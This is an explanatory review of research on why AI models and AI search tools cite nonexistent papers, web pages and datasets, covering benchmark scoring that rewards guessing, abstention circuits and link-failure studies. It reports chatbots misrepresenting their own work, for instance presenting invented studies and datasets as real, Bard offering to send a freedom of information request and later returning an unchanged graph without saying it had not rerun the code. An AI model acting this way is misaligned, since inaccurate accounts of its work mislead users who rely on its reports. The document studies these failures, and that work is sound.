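The longer study checks seven fields separately in the 68 partly wrong records. Titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts. Co-authors and journal names were almost always wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations, and volume and page numbers remained unreliable even for famous papers. Niimi's explanation is that people mention the title and first author wherever they discuss a paper, but rarely print the other details outside a reference list. This fits the prediction that arbitrary, rarely repeated details are hardest to learn.

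Accuracy on the year had almost no relation to how often a paper had been cited (a correlation of 0.04). Niimi suggests that the model estimates the year from when research on the topic was most active. A simpler possibility is that the model copied the year from the sample record in the prompt, which was dated 2023. The prompt also asked for recent papers. All four of the faulty records that the study prints as typical errors are dated 2023, though the real papers are from 2020 to 2022.

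Fame can also cause errors when two well-known works are similar. Goodfellow is first author of both "Generative adversarial nets" (2014) and "Generative adversarial networks" (2020). GPT-4.1 combined them into "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", with the later paper's journal but a different year, volume and page range. Niimi calls this memory interference and compares it, only as an analogy, to a type of neural network in which similar stored patterns merge.

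Studies in other fields support the link with frequency in training text. Rao and colleagues describe work by Linardon and others in which 28% to 29% of references on less-studied mental disorders were fabricated, compared with 6% for major depression. They also describe a study by Dahl and others in which models made the fewest errors about US Supreme Court cases and the most about district court cases. Neither study measured training text directly, but major depression and the Supreme Court surely appear in it more often.

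### Why later training leaves the guessing in place

After pretraining, developers train a model to follow instructions and to give answers that people or automatic graders rate highly. This stage could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests reward guessing instead.

Suppose a model's best guess has probability p of being right. A typical test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". The expected score for guessing is:

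p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

If "I don't know" and a wrong answer both score 0, guessing raises a model's expected score whenever it has any chance of being right. A model with a 5% chance of naming the right dataset will therefore score higher on average if it names one.

Now suppose the test deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is a number between 0 and 1 that the examiner chooses. The expected score for guessing becomes:

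p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Multiplying by (1 − t) shows that this is positive only if p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. So the examiner can set the confidence a model needs before it should answer. A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3, and 0.9 requires 9. (The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 30% sure of a reference can expect 0.3 − 2.1 = −1.8 points for giving it, so it would do better to say that it doesn't know.

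Nine of the ten popular benchmarks examined in the paper graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". A later version of the work in *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), gives an example of how this grading rewards guessing. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost everything and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, but its accuracy was slightly lower than o4-mini's.

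The *Nature* paper also reports an experiment with four leading models and 4,326 SimpleQA questions. As a safeguard, each model answered every question twice and gave its answer only if the two attempts agreed. This reduced errors but also lowered accuracy, because the models withheld some correct answers. A developer who looks only at accuracy would therefore have a reason to reject the safeguard. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in each question and penalised errors accordingly, the safeguard improved every model's score.

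The experiment does not show that this kind of scoring caused the models to guess, and new scoring rules may not be enough to stop them. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero when Kalai and colleagues set the penalty at 3 or 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the attempted answers were right. The models declined more questions as the stated penalty rose, but not nearly enough. Training on such rules might correct this, but the experiment used them only in testing.

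Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the 2025 work, described it as "entirely theoretical" in a talk (Vempala, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*). The practical importance of the incentive it identifies depends on how much laboratories optimise for these benchmarks. Other parts of training may create the same incentive. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to human raters, who often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hesitant one. Developers use these ratings to train a reward model, which scores answers and inherits the preference. If so, changing the benchmarks would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

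Another objection is that hallucination is inevitable whatever the incentives. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) describes a proof by Xu and others that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. But Xu and others define hallucination as any mismatch with the correct output, so "I don't know" presumably counts as hallucination whenever an answer exists. Their proof concerns a system that has to answer everything, and it leaves open whether a system could avoid false answers by declining some questions, like the program that answers from a database and otherwise says "I don't know".

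The guessing argument explains invented references less well than invented birthdays. Most of the ten benchmarks grade a multiple-choice letter, a final answer or a piece of working code. These graders don't check references, so a model loses no points for giving the right answer with an invented one. The scoring may teach models a general habit of answering that carries over to references. Models would have a more direct incentive to invent references if human raters preferred answers with sources but didn't open the links.

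### Does asking for citations cause the invention?

In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) concludes that citation hallucination seems to be "prompt-induced rather than intrinsic", meaning that models invent references because someone asks for them. Naser tested ten commercial models without web search on about 100 topics in structural engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models produced 69,557 references, but Naser's software found none in the 3,030 replies to what the paper calls "unprompted" questions.

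The prompts in the appendix don't support that conclusion. The "unprompted" version left out the request for references and also told the model twice not to cite any papers. The software also applied a stricter rule to these replies, counting a citation only if it had at least two of three features: an author with a year, a named journal or conference, and either a DOI or volume and page numbers. "Smith (2019)" alone would not count. The result therefore shows that models follow an instruction not to cite. Testing whether they volunteer invented references would require a question that neither requests nor forbids citations.

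The prompt that did request references told the model to cite only papers it was confident existed, but also to list at least eight, and a model may not be able to do both on a narrow topic. The two GPT-5 models in the test gave roughly half as many references as most of the others, and a smaller share of their references failed to match a real paper. Naser suggests that their training may have led them to cite only when confident. If so, requiring a minimum number of references pushes a model towards inventing them more than just asking for references does.

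Naser also compared requests for recent work with requests for classic papers. Of the references to recent work, 74.1% had no confirmed match in three scholarly databases, compared with 55.0% for classics, and the share was higher for recent work in all ten models. This supports the memory explanation, because recent papers appear in fewer training texts or came out after training ended. Both percentages greatly overstate the rate of fabrication, because more than half of the references without a confirmed match were near matches. Naser had another model look up 75 near matches on the web, and it identified 71 as real papers.

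A request for references plausibly creates a place in the answer that the model has to fill, although the experiment doesn't show that asking causes invention. This matters for search products because they build that request into every answer, even if the user only asked whether London has a hydrant dataset. When Rao and colleagues tested three search models on expert questions, for example, their instructions required numbered citations with web addresses from academic or scholarly sources. A model with no suitable page would have to break the instructions, use a poor source or make one up.

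A developer could let the model leave a claim without a source. That would reduce fabricated links, but the answer might still present a nonexistent dataset as real, and the reader would no longer have a dead link that could reveal the mistake. It would be better to let the model say that it found no source for the claim.

### How invention survives a search

Search removes much of the problem because it gives the model real addresses to copy. Rao and colleagues describe a study by Wu and others of medical answers, in which models without web access gave valid addresses only 40% to 70% of the time, while models with search invented none. But when Rao and colleagues tested ten search systems on a wider range of subjects, all ten gave some dead addresses with no archived copy. They and other researchers have proposed several explanations, some with much better evidence than others.

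**Addresses from memory.** Experiments partly support the idea that models type addresses from memory even when they have fetched pages. According to Rao and colleagues, Wallat and others found that up to 57% of citations in answers with retrieved documents were "post-rationalized": the model wrote a claim from memory, then cited a document that superficially matched it. But these citations still pointed to real documents. It is a reasonable guess, but only a guess, that a model sometimes types an address from memory when none of the documents seems close enough.

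For commercial products, the evidence comes from dead links. Rao and colleagues found that four OpenAI models with search produced no stale links, meaning dead links that have an archived copy. Based on the published rates, these models gave about 109 dead links in total. In reports from OpenAI's deep research agent, about two thirds of the dead links had an archived copy. Genuine search results should include some stale links, so Rao and colleagues infer that the four models were writing addresses without basing them on search results.

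The difference is too large to be chance, but a result of exactly zero might also come from a measurement fault. For example, if the links from these four models ended in a tracking code, the archive lookup might have missed copies of real pages. Rao and colleagues say they can't confirm their explanation without access to OpenAI's systems. A company could settle the question by comparing each link in an answer with its record of fetched pages.

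Rao and colleagues found that the two agents they tested invented web addresses more often, on average, than ordinary search models. They suspect, but have not confirmed, that this is because agents blend real addresses. For example, an agent might open the London Datastore's page on fire stations and a borough's page on hydrants, then write an address that begins like one and ends like the other.

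The agents' higher average comes almost entirely from Google's agent. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than the average search model, so taking many steps is not enough to cause the problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro allows a fairer comparison because it was used in both roles. By Rao and colleagues' measure, it invented 4.8% of its addresses with ordinary search and 13.3% as a deep research agent. Something about the longer process seems to matter, at least in Google's system. The agent could be blending the addresses of different pages, or it might lose track of early pages and fill the gaps from memory. Its log could help distinguish these explanations, because a blended address should share parts with two or more pages the agent had opened.

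**Empty or blocked results.** A search may find nothing useful, or a site may block the system from reading a page, as sites commonly do with automated visitors. When Rao and colleagues checked links from three search models, sites blocked their software on 6.6% to 17% of the links, depending on the model. Many of these sites belonged to academic publishers, although a search company may have access that a researcher's software lacks. If the model still has to produce an answer with sources, it may supply the missing information from memory.

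The closest evidence comes from experiments that withhold information from a model. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) tested older OpenAI models with instructions to abstain when evidence was missing. On a set of 50 questions, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never answered when they should have abstained, but they also declined 10% of the questions they could have answered. Models can therefore avoid answering without evidence, though this was a small test with an explicit instruction.

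A smaller model may fail to act even on a clear warning. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-5-nano a tool that checks whether web addresses work. The model used the tool but kept proposing addresses the tool had already flagged, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction.

### Signals that an answer is missing

Interpretability researchers, who study the calculations inside a model, have looked for the point in those calculations that determines whether it answers. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models, all much smaller than the leading commercial ones, on three sets of questions, some of which had no answer. In one set, they made questions unanswerable by removing a document the model needed, which resembles a search that misses the key page.

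Before a model writes its first token, it has a score for every token it could choose. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer, such as "Yes", and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "Unsure". A positive result means the model leans towards answering. This margin matched whether the model then answered or abstained in 97.6% of cases.

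In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the unanswerable one had the lower margin about 81% of the time, so the models did contain information about whether they could answer. Yet they still leaned towards answering on 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for the best model to 41% for the worst.

Nguyen and colleagues traced the decision whether to answer to a small part of each model, typically about 5% of its components. Components in earlier layers make an answer more likely, and those in later layers counteract this, but often too weakly to reverse the decision. The team trained a small separate program to decide whether the model should answer, based on the activity of these components. Its decisions were right more often than the model's, by 12.2 percentage points. This is good evidence that the models fail to use information they already contain.

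It is less clear that the abstention signal is simply too weak. If weakness were the whole problem, amplifying the components that favour abstaining should have reduced unwarranted answers, but even a 1,000-fold increase had little effect. By contrast, amplifying the components that favour answering by a factor of ten almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions.

Nguyen and colleagues also cite earlier work on circuits that recognise familiar names and cause hallucinations when they misfire. References seem especially likely to trigger this error, because invented ones often include a real journal and real surnames. A model might recognise those names and treat the whole reference as familiar, though this extrapolates from experiments on other kinds of question.

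These findings are also hard to apply to search answers because the margin measures a decision about whether to answer, made before the first word. A model may have enough information to begin a good answer to a request for papers on hydrant maintenance. Several hundred words later, it may be in the middle of a list where the format calls for another title and link, and lack the information to supply them.

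## How often search answers cite pages that do not exist

### Links to news stories

In February 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested whether AI search tools could identify a news article from a passage of its text. The researchers chose ten articles from each of 20 publishers and copied one excerpt from each article, using only excerpts for which Google returned the original article among its first three results. They gave each excerpt to eight tools and asked for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address, making 1,600 queries in total. The tools were ChatGPT Search, DeepSeek Search, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, two versions of Grok, and the free and paid versions of Perplexity, an AI search engine.

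Columbia Journalism Review reported that the tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly. Perplexity's free version got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of its 200 articles, expressed doubt in only 15 answers and never declined to answer. Copilot was the only tool that declined more questions than it answered. The paid tools, Perplexity Pro and Grok 3, gave more correct answers than their free equivalents but also more wrong ones, mainly because they declined less often.

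Grok 3 linked to an error page in 154 of its 200 answers. More than half of Gemini's answers also had a fabricated or broken link. Grok 2 often linked to the publisher's home page rather than the article. The researchers did not separate invented addresses from ones that had once worked. But Google could still find every article in the test, so few of the failed links can have been old addresses of the right article. Most of Grok 3's failed links were probably invented, although some may have belonged to other articles that publishers had taken down.

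The researchers acknowledged that people don't normally use search tools this way. They ran each query once, and a second run would probably have given different answers. They also warned against extending the results to all models or news organisations. Some publishers in the test blocked the tools' crawlers (the programs that collect web pages), so a tool sometimes could not read the article directly. The researchers expected it to report this. The test measured how a tool responds when someone asks for one exact address that it may not have. An ordinary question is easier because many pages could support the answer, so Grok 3's 77% is weak evidence about its links in everyday use.

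The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran a larger test with the BBC that year. For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions that news audiences had asked to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June. Journalists rated 2,709 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them. Sourcing problems were the most common, with significant ones in 31% of answers. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, ChatGPT in 24%, and Copilot and Perplexity in 15% each.

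"Sourcing" in these percentages covered much more than fabricated sources, although they are often quoted in discussions of fabrication. An answer could fail because its source didn't support a claim, because it had no sources, or because it credited a claim to an organisation without a link to check it. Gemini failed mostly in the last two ways, and 42% of its answers gave no link to a specific page. When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked how the Los Angeles fires had started, Gemini attributed several points to CBC News and supplied five links, which could all be to real pages but did not include any from CBC.

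The journalists also found invented links from Gemini, Copilot and ChatGPT. Some appeared to lead to the broadcasters' own sites. The Norwegian broadcaster NRK worried that readers who followed such a link on a polarising topic would think it had removed an article without explanation. The questions may have encouraged these links, because each began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. The EBU suspects that this instruction led Gemini to name broadcasters it hadn't linked to, and the same instruction could also lead a model to guess an address on a broadcaster's site.

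The BBC had run a similar test a few months earlier. In the BBC's results, the share of answers with a significant problem of any kind fell from 51% to 37% between the two rounds. The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it hoped to continue the research on a rolling basis. At a United Nations event in July 2026, the EBU called for stricter rules on AI and news, but Advanced Television's coverage, *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), still relied on the October 2025 figures.

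### From percentages to links per answer

In April 2026, Rao and colleagues published the most detailed figures on whether cited pages exist. They used answers that other researchers had collected for a benchmark called DRBench, covering 100 research tasks in Chinese and English on subjects such as finance, science and technology. They tested the links from ten systems and counted a dead link as hallucinated if the Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. The share of links counted as hallucinated ranged from 3.0% to 13.3% across the systems.

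The last column of this table shows the expected number of invented links per answer, which is the rate per link multiplied by the average number of links. Systems with the same rate can differ on this number because some cite far more pages than others.

| System | Links per answer | Dead links | Hallucinated links | Hallucinated links per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, deep research | 113.1 | 18.5% | 13.3% | 15.0 |
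| OpenAI deep research | 41.2 | 10.1% | 3.5% | 1.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24.3 | 5.4% | 4.6% | 1.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 17.4 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.1 | 5.9% | 4.8% | 0.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.4 | 7.8% | 3.0% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4o mini, search version | 4.0 | 8.7% | 8.7% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4o, search version | 3.9 | 8.8% | 8.8% | 0.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.4 | 5.4% | 5.4% | 0.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 3.0 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 0.2 |

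Reports from Google's agent had about 15 hallucinated links on average, and reports from OpenAI's agent had between one and two. GPT-4o had the second-highest rate per link, but it cited so few pages that a user would see about one hallucinated link in every three answers. If the hallucinated links are spread evenly across reports, someone who opens five random links in a report from Google's agent has about a one in two chance of hitting at least one, compared with about one in six for OpenAI's agent. However, a few reports could contain most of the hallucinated links.

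When all links are pooled, the two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of theirs and the eight simpler search systems 4.8%. Google's agent produced about nine tenths of the agents' hallucinated links. Weighting each system equally narrows the gap to 8.4% versus 5.7%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may do better because it bases its writing more closely on the pages it visited, perhaps by citing only those, but they couldn't inspect either product.

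Rao and colleagues report 53,090 links for the ten systems, but the total should be 23,269, the sum of their own counts for each system. The larger number probably covers all 23 systems in the benchmark. Of the 13 systems they left out, some lacked usable text or links, and three others had a hallucination rate of 100%. Rao and colleagues took that rate as a sign that the three systems had not really searched, but it could also come from a fault in the data, since the same records had no valid result for whether the links opened. The 3% to 13% range describes only ten products from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and other companies' products could be much worse.

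The researchers' method of extracting links may also have caused some real addresses to be counted as hallucinated. Their software looked for text that begins with "http://" or "https://". Such software can cut an address short at a bracket, or run past its end in Chinese text, which doesn't put spaces between words. Both mistakes turn a working address into one that never existed, so the archive has no copy of it. Rao and colleagues report no check for this. They could estimate the effect by comparing a few hundred of the hallucinated addresses with the original answers.

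### Dead links by subject

Rao and colleagues also tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on ExpertQA, a set of 2,177 questions written by specialists in 32 fields. Of the 168,021 links the models gave, 8.2% were dead. The rate was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. They did not publish how many of the dead links had archived copies, so these figures can't be compared with the hallucination rates above, though the paper's conclusion groups the two results together.

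Few of these dead links are likely to be fabricated, because Rao and colleagues took the addresses from the providers' search records rather than the text of the answers.

The share of dead links ranged from 5.4% for business to 11.4% for theology. All three models had high rates in theology, but their rates differed widely in other fields. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude's links were dead, compared with 7.1% of GPT-5.1's and 5.3% of Gemini's. In classical studies, GPT-5.1 had the highest rate, 13.8%, and Claude had 7.1%. Rao and colleagues point out that medical pages move or disappear as clinical guidelines change and health organisations rebuild their sites. That would affect every search service, however, and Gemini's low rate suggests that a service can avoid most of these dead links by keeping its index up to date.

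Rao and colleagues also conclude that systems with more citations tend to have less reliable ones. GPT-5.1 had 46.4 links per question, compared with Gemini's 10.7, and about twice Gemini's rate of dead links. But the search records include pages that the answers never cited, so the comparison reflects what each company logs more than how selectively its model cites.

The rate of dead links can depend heavily on how researchers count links that software can't check. Reddit, which blocks software that checks many pages quickly, accounted for 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links. Rao and colleagues opened a sample of these individually, found that the pages worked, and counted all the Reddit links as live, which gave GPT-5.1 a dead-link rate of 8.5%. Excluding Reddit links raises the rate to 10.4%, which is higher than Claude's, and counting them all as dead raises it to 26.7%.

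### Links in people's own conversations

Benchmark questions are harder than most of what people ask. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) instead studied conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. ChatGPT supplied most of the data, with 42,273 answers that used web search and 168,510 cited links. The researchers used a version of Rao and colleagues' rule, counting a link as hallucinated if the site reported the page as missing and the Wayback Machine had no copy. The rate was 1.9% for ChatGPT, 1.7% for DeepSeek, 1.2% for Claude and 0.3% for Grok.

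They also sent 1,000 of the users' opening questions to models released between February and May 2026. By this rule, 1 of GPT-5.3's 534 links was hallucinated, as were 6 of Grok 4.3's 4,406 and 121 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's 6,790 (1.8%). OpenAI now recommends a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, for search, so even these results come from an earlier generation.

These rates, though low, probably overstate how often search answers cite pages that never existed. Amani and colleagues recorded whether each cited address had appeared in the system's search results. Of the links they classed as hallucinated, 3,190 of ChatGPT's 3,277 and all 121 of Claude Sonnet 4.6's had appeared there. A search service normally lists a page because its software once fetched it, so most of these pages were probably real but have since gone and were never archived. Some addresses may also carry tracking codes that made the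 archive lookup fail. Alternatively, the model may have guessed an address and tried to open it, which could put the address into the log of search results.

For ChatGPT, 87 links were dead, had no archived copy and did not match any search result, about 0.05% of all its cited links. By the researchers' count, a user would meet a hallucinated link in roughly one of every 13 ChatGPT answers that used search. Counting only those 87 links, the rate is about one in 490. For Claude, 8 of 5,668 links met all three conditions, and for Grok, none of 1,950 did. DeepSeek's logs attach citations only to search results, so they can't show whether its model generated any addresses from memory.

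Of the 8,930 links ChatGPT cited that matched no search result, nearly 89% opened normally. Wikipedia was by far the most common site. Its addresses follow its article titles, so a model can write one correctly from memory. The share of citations that were unmatched fell from about 7% for GPT-4o to 1.5% for GPT-5 and 0.1% for GPT-5.2, although it was 2.5% for the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering.

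The same data can be used to estimate roughly what share of web pages that no longer exist are held in the Wayback Machine, a question that Rao and colleagues left open. If all 5,756 dead links in ChatGPT's search results once led to real pages, coverage was about 45%, because 2,566 of them had an archived copy. The same calculation gives 56% for Claude's conversations and 36% for DeepSeek's. All three are much lower than the 100% that the rule assumes.

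With coverage of 45%, the formula *invented = dead − (archived ÷ coverage)* changes several of Rao and colleagues' results:

- **Google's agent** falls from 13.3% to about 7%, or from 15 invented links per report to about eight.
- **OpenAI's agent and both Claude models** fall to zero. They may still have invented some addresses, but archive gaps alone could explain all of their unarchived dead links.
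- **Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash** with ordinary search fall from nearly 5% to about 3.5%.
- **The four OpenAI search models** stay between 5.4% and 8.8%, because none of their dead links had an archived copy and there is nothing to scale up.

These corrections are approximate. The two studies cover different pages, and Amani and colleagues counted a page as dead only if it returned an explicit "not found" or "gone" message, whereas Rao and colleagues also counted pages with server errors or failed connections.

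Another limitation of the conversation data is that they include links only from answers that used search. In the test with 1,000 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 825, Grok 4.3 for 766, DeepSeek's model for 584 and GPT-5.3 for only 140. Any address that GPT-5.3 gave in the other 860 answers came from memory and is not counted in its very low rate. Amani and colleagues found that the models were generally good at judging when they could answer without a search. But their ratings covered factual accuracy, completeness and relevance, and a model can answer a question correctly without being able to give the address of a page that confirms the answer.

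### Why published rates differ so much

Published error rates for AI citations range from less than 1% to more than 90%, mostly because researchers counted different things and gave the systems different tasks.

| Test | Systems | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia Journalism Review | Grok 3 with search, February 2025 | Answers with a link to an error page | 77% |
| Wu and others | Models without search, medical questions | Addresses that were not valid | 30% to 60% |
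| EBU | Four assistants, mid-2025 | Answers with any significant sourcing problem | 31% |
| Rao and colleagues, research tasks | Ten systems with search, 2025 | Dead links with no archived copy | 3.0% to 13.3% |
| Rao and colleagues, expert questions | Three models with search | Dead links in search records | 4.2% to 9.4% |
| Amani and colleagues | Real conversations and early 2026 models, with search | Missing pages with no archived copy | 0.1% to 1.9% |

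Search makes the largest difference. In their medical study, published in *Nature Communications* in April 2025, Wu and others checked the Wayback Machine for the invalid addresses given by models without web access. They found few archived copies and concluded that the models had made the addresses up. Other tests without search give similar or worse results. Rao and colleagues describe one by Xu and others, who collected 375,000 citations from 13 models in 40 fields and found hallucination rates from 14% to 95%. These rates cover whole references, not just addresses, so they are only loosely comparable, but no test of ordinary questions with search has found rates close to them.

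Wu and others' finding that models with search invented no addresses may be consistent with Rao and colleagues' results. Wu and others tested only medical questions and no deep research agents. Rao and colleagues took their medical links from the search records, where they counted dead links without separating out the invented ones. A zero rate in one sample also doesn't show that a system never invents an address.

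The rate also depends on whether it is a share of links, answers or claims, so the same system can look good on one measure and bad on another. In Rao and colleagues' test, 8.8% of GPT-4o's links were hallucinated. If those links were spread evenly, about 30% of its answers would have had at least one. On the same assumption, virtually every report from Google's agent would have had at least one.

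Petrova (2026) reports in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google's AI search summaries* that one in nine claims in Google's AI Overviews lacks support in the cited sources. A headline writer could easily turn that into "11% of AI citations are false", which would look comparable to Rao and colleagues' 13%. But the two figures measure different things, since every page cited for an unsupported claim may exist. A product can improve on one measure while getting worse on the other.

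A model's rate can vary even within one paper. Before an experiment in correcting bad links, Rao and colleagues used a newer checking tool to measure dead links in answers to 435 of the ExpertQA questions. Claude's rate was 4.9%, about half its rate in the main test. GPT-5.1's was 16.0%, nearly double. Gemini's rose from 4.2% to 6.1%. The questions, the tool and the answers all differed, and Rao and colleagues did not separate their effects. A difference of a few percentage points between two models in two studies is therefore very weak evidence that the models themselves differ.

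The questions people ask also affect how often a system needs an obscure page. Amani and colleagues found that travel, weather and shopping were among the subjects most likely to trigger a search. Large, popular sites cover those subjects well, and the systems tended to cite such sites. DRBench was built to resemble doctoral-level research, which depends more on specialised pages. People who use AI search to plan a trip should therefore expect a rate of nonexistent citations closer to Amani and colleagues' results, while those who ask an agent for a literature review should expect one closer to Rao and colleagues'.

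The model's age is the last big factor, and the hardest to isolate. Grok 3 linked to an error page in 77% of its answers in February 2025. In 2026, about 0.6% of Grok 4.3's links led to a missing page, whether or not the page had been archived, and a further 7% could not be checked. The tasks were different, and one test used the consumer product while the other used the developer interface. Still, if Grok had generated addresses as it did in early 2025, a set of more than 4,000 links should have contained far more failures. OpenAI's models also improved, from a failure rate of between 5% and 9% in Rao and colleagues' test to one failed link in 534, though with such a small sample the true rate could be around 1%. Part of the improvement may have come from using software to attach links instead of having the model generate them.

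### Has search solved the problem?

In *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025), Aaron Tay, a librarian who follows AI research tools, argues that tools built for academic search have largely solved the problem of citations to works that don't exist, which he calls "ghost references". Early chatbots produced many because they cited from memory. Academic tools such as Elicit and Scopus AI instead search a fixed database of papers. In one common design, the model writes only an identifying code for the passage it used. Separate software checks that the code belongs to a retrieved document and replaces it with the full reference, so the model never writes an author, title or web address.

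Tay cites a 2023 thesis that found even early versions of these tools did not fabricate references, and says ghost references no longer seem to be a serious issue at his institution. Rao and colleagues describe a medical study with a similar result. On a scale of reference errors where 11 is the worst, Elicit scored 1, while ChatGPT 3.5 and Microsoft's Bing both scored 11. Bing's chatbot could search the web, so Elicit's advantage seems to come from its fixed database and the way it builds references as much as from search.

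None of the link studies tested academic tools, so none contradicts Tay on them. His argument also fits much of the evidence on general chatbots. Search reduced the share of invalid medical addresses from between 30% and 60% to none in Wu and others' sample, and the 2026 conversation data suggest that ChatGPT and Claude now invent far fewer than 1% of the links in answers that use search. The clearest exception is Google's deep research agent from 2025, which searched extensively but still invented perhaps one address in 14, even after a generous allowance for gaps in the archive. Four of OpenAI's search models from the same period may also be exceptions. None of their dead links had been archived, though a measurement fault may explain that.

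Tay qualifies his claim because general chatbots search the open web, which contains references to papers that don't exist. Some of these references come from language models and others are older human mistakes. Link counts don't capture this problem. His example is a nonexistent paper with 43 citations in Google Scholar, an index of academic work. When Google Scholar finds a reference but not the work itself, it can create an entry from the reference alone, and that entry looks like evidence that the work exists.

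When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find this paper, it described the paper as real and linked to a page from another journal that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake, but its answers changed with the wording of the question. The free version's link works, so it would count as valid under both Rao and colleagues' method and Amani and colleagues'. A system could therefore reduce its rate of hallucinated links to zero and still direct users to papers that do not exist.

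## Datasets and archive records that do not exist

An AI search answer can name a dataset or an archive file without linking to it. Link checkers can't test a name, so counts of dead links miss these errors. Answers about data can be wrong in at least five ways:

- Nobody ever collected or published the dataset.
- The dataset is real but lacks the variables or years that the answer describes.
- The answer credits a figure to a real statistical body that never published it.
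- The chatbot made the data up and presented it as something it had found.
- The answer cites an archive file or catalogue number that no archive holds.

Most of these have documented examples, some clearer than others. No published case seems to show a chatbot inventing a variable or a year for a real dataset, but such cases would be hard to notice because the user finds the dataset under the right name, and only the file or its documentation shows that the variable or year is missing.

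### The 2023 workshops

*Prompting Datasets* (Walker, Koutsiana and colleagues, 2023) describes an early study of 23 people who used chatbots to look for data. Three workshops produced 27 chats and 268 queries. AI experts in London used GPT-3.5, political activists in Berlin used GPT-4, and data professionals in London used Bard, the forerunner of Google's Gemini. Only Bard could search the web; OpenAI had suspended GPT-4's search two days before the Berlin workshop. Fifteen participants called their search somewhat successful, and three called it fully successful.

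One participant asked Bard for data on fire hydrants. Bard replied "Sure" and produced part of a dataset, which it labeled fictional. The label seems to have appeared with the data, so this was not a fabricated source, but it was a poor answer for someone who wanted real data.

In another chat, ChatGPT presented a study as real. When a participant later asked, "are you lying?", it replied that the study was a "fictitious example".

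The clearest case of an invented dataset came from a request for data on music and emotion. One participant told the chatbot that the "MusicEmo" dataset on its list did not exist, which was why the chatbot couldn't find a link, and asked it to remove the entry. The participant had to correct the list repeatedly. Walker and colleagues treat the dataset as hallucinated, though the evidence they print is the participant's own statement.

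Chatbots can also deny that real data exists. GPT-3.5 told one participant that there was no dataset in a field of hate-speech research. The participant then named one, CONAN, and asked whether the people who labelled its text were experts. GPT-3.5 said yes, and described a professional team of linguists and social scientists who had received written guidelines and training. It gave no source and did not explain where these details came from, though it had earlier said that no dataset existed.

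Walker and colleagues did not report whether this description was accurate. If it was wrong, it would be close to the missing case of a real dataset with invented contents. GPT-3.5 may have had information about CONAN that it needed the name to retrieve, or it may have just agreed with the participant. The researchers could have tested this by asking the same question about a made-up dataset.

Twenty participants asked for a link or source after the first answer, but this was not a reliable check. One participant expected a direct request for links to fail, so they asked for "directions on how to access the datasets" instead. The chatbot supplied links, but all of them were wrong. Bard also agreed to send a freedom of information request for a participant and said it would provide updates.

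Another participant asked Bard to correct a graph of conditions inside a fusion reactor and received the same graph again. Bard produced three draft explanations. All three mentioned that the image was unchanged, but only one mentioned that Bard had not rerun the code.

The Open Data Institute (ODI), which took part in the research, reported that the chatbots had given participants fictitious reports, graphs and sources. Neither the ODI nor the paper reports how many of the suggested datasets were fictitious. Walker and colleagues did not check many of the chatbots' statements, so the workshops show that chatbots can invent sources but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

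### How often chatbots invent datasets

*Data Discovery using LLMs* (Kreutz, Perry and Friedrich, 2025) describes a study in which 32 researchers looked for data using versions of ChatGPT or Perplexity that could search the web. In February and March 2025, each participant did two tasks of up to seven minutes, one of them with the chatbot playing a helpful colleague. The team collected 264 pairs of prompts and answers and analysed features such as length, wording and ChatGPT's use of emojis. They deliberately did not judge whether the answers were correct, so the study doesn't show how many of the suggested datasets existed.

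In the task with Leslie, people with little experience of chatbots rated the performance higher than experienced users did. No one can tell which group was more accurate without checking the answers. But Kreutz and colleagues published the conversations, so another team could look up every dataset named in them. This would take little work and give a first estimate of how many do not exist.

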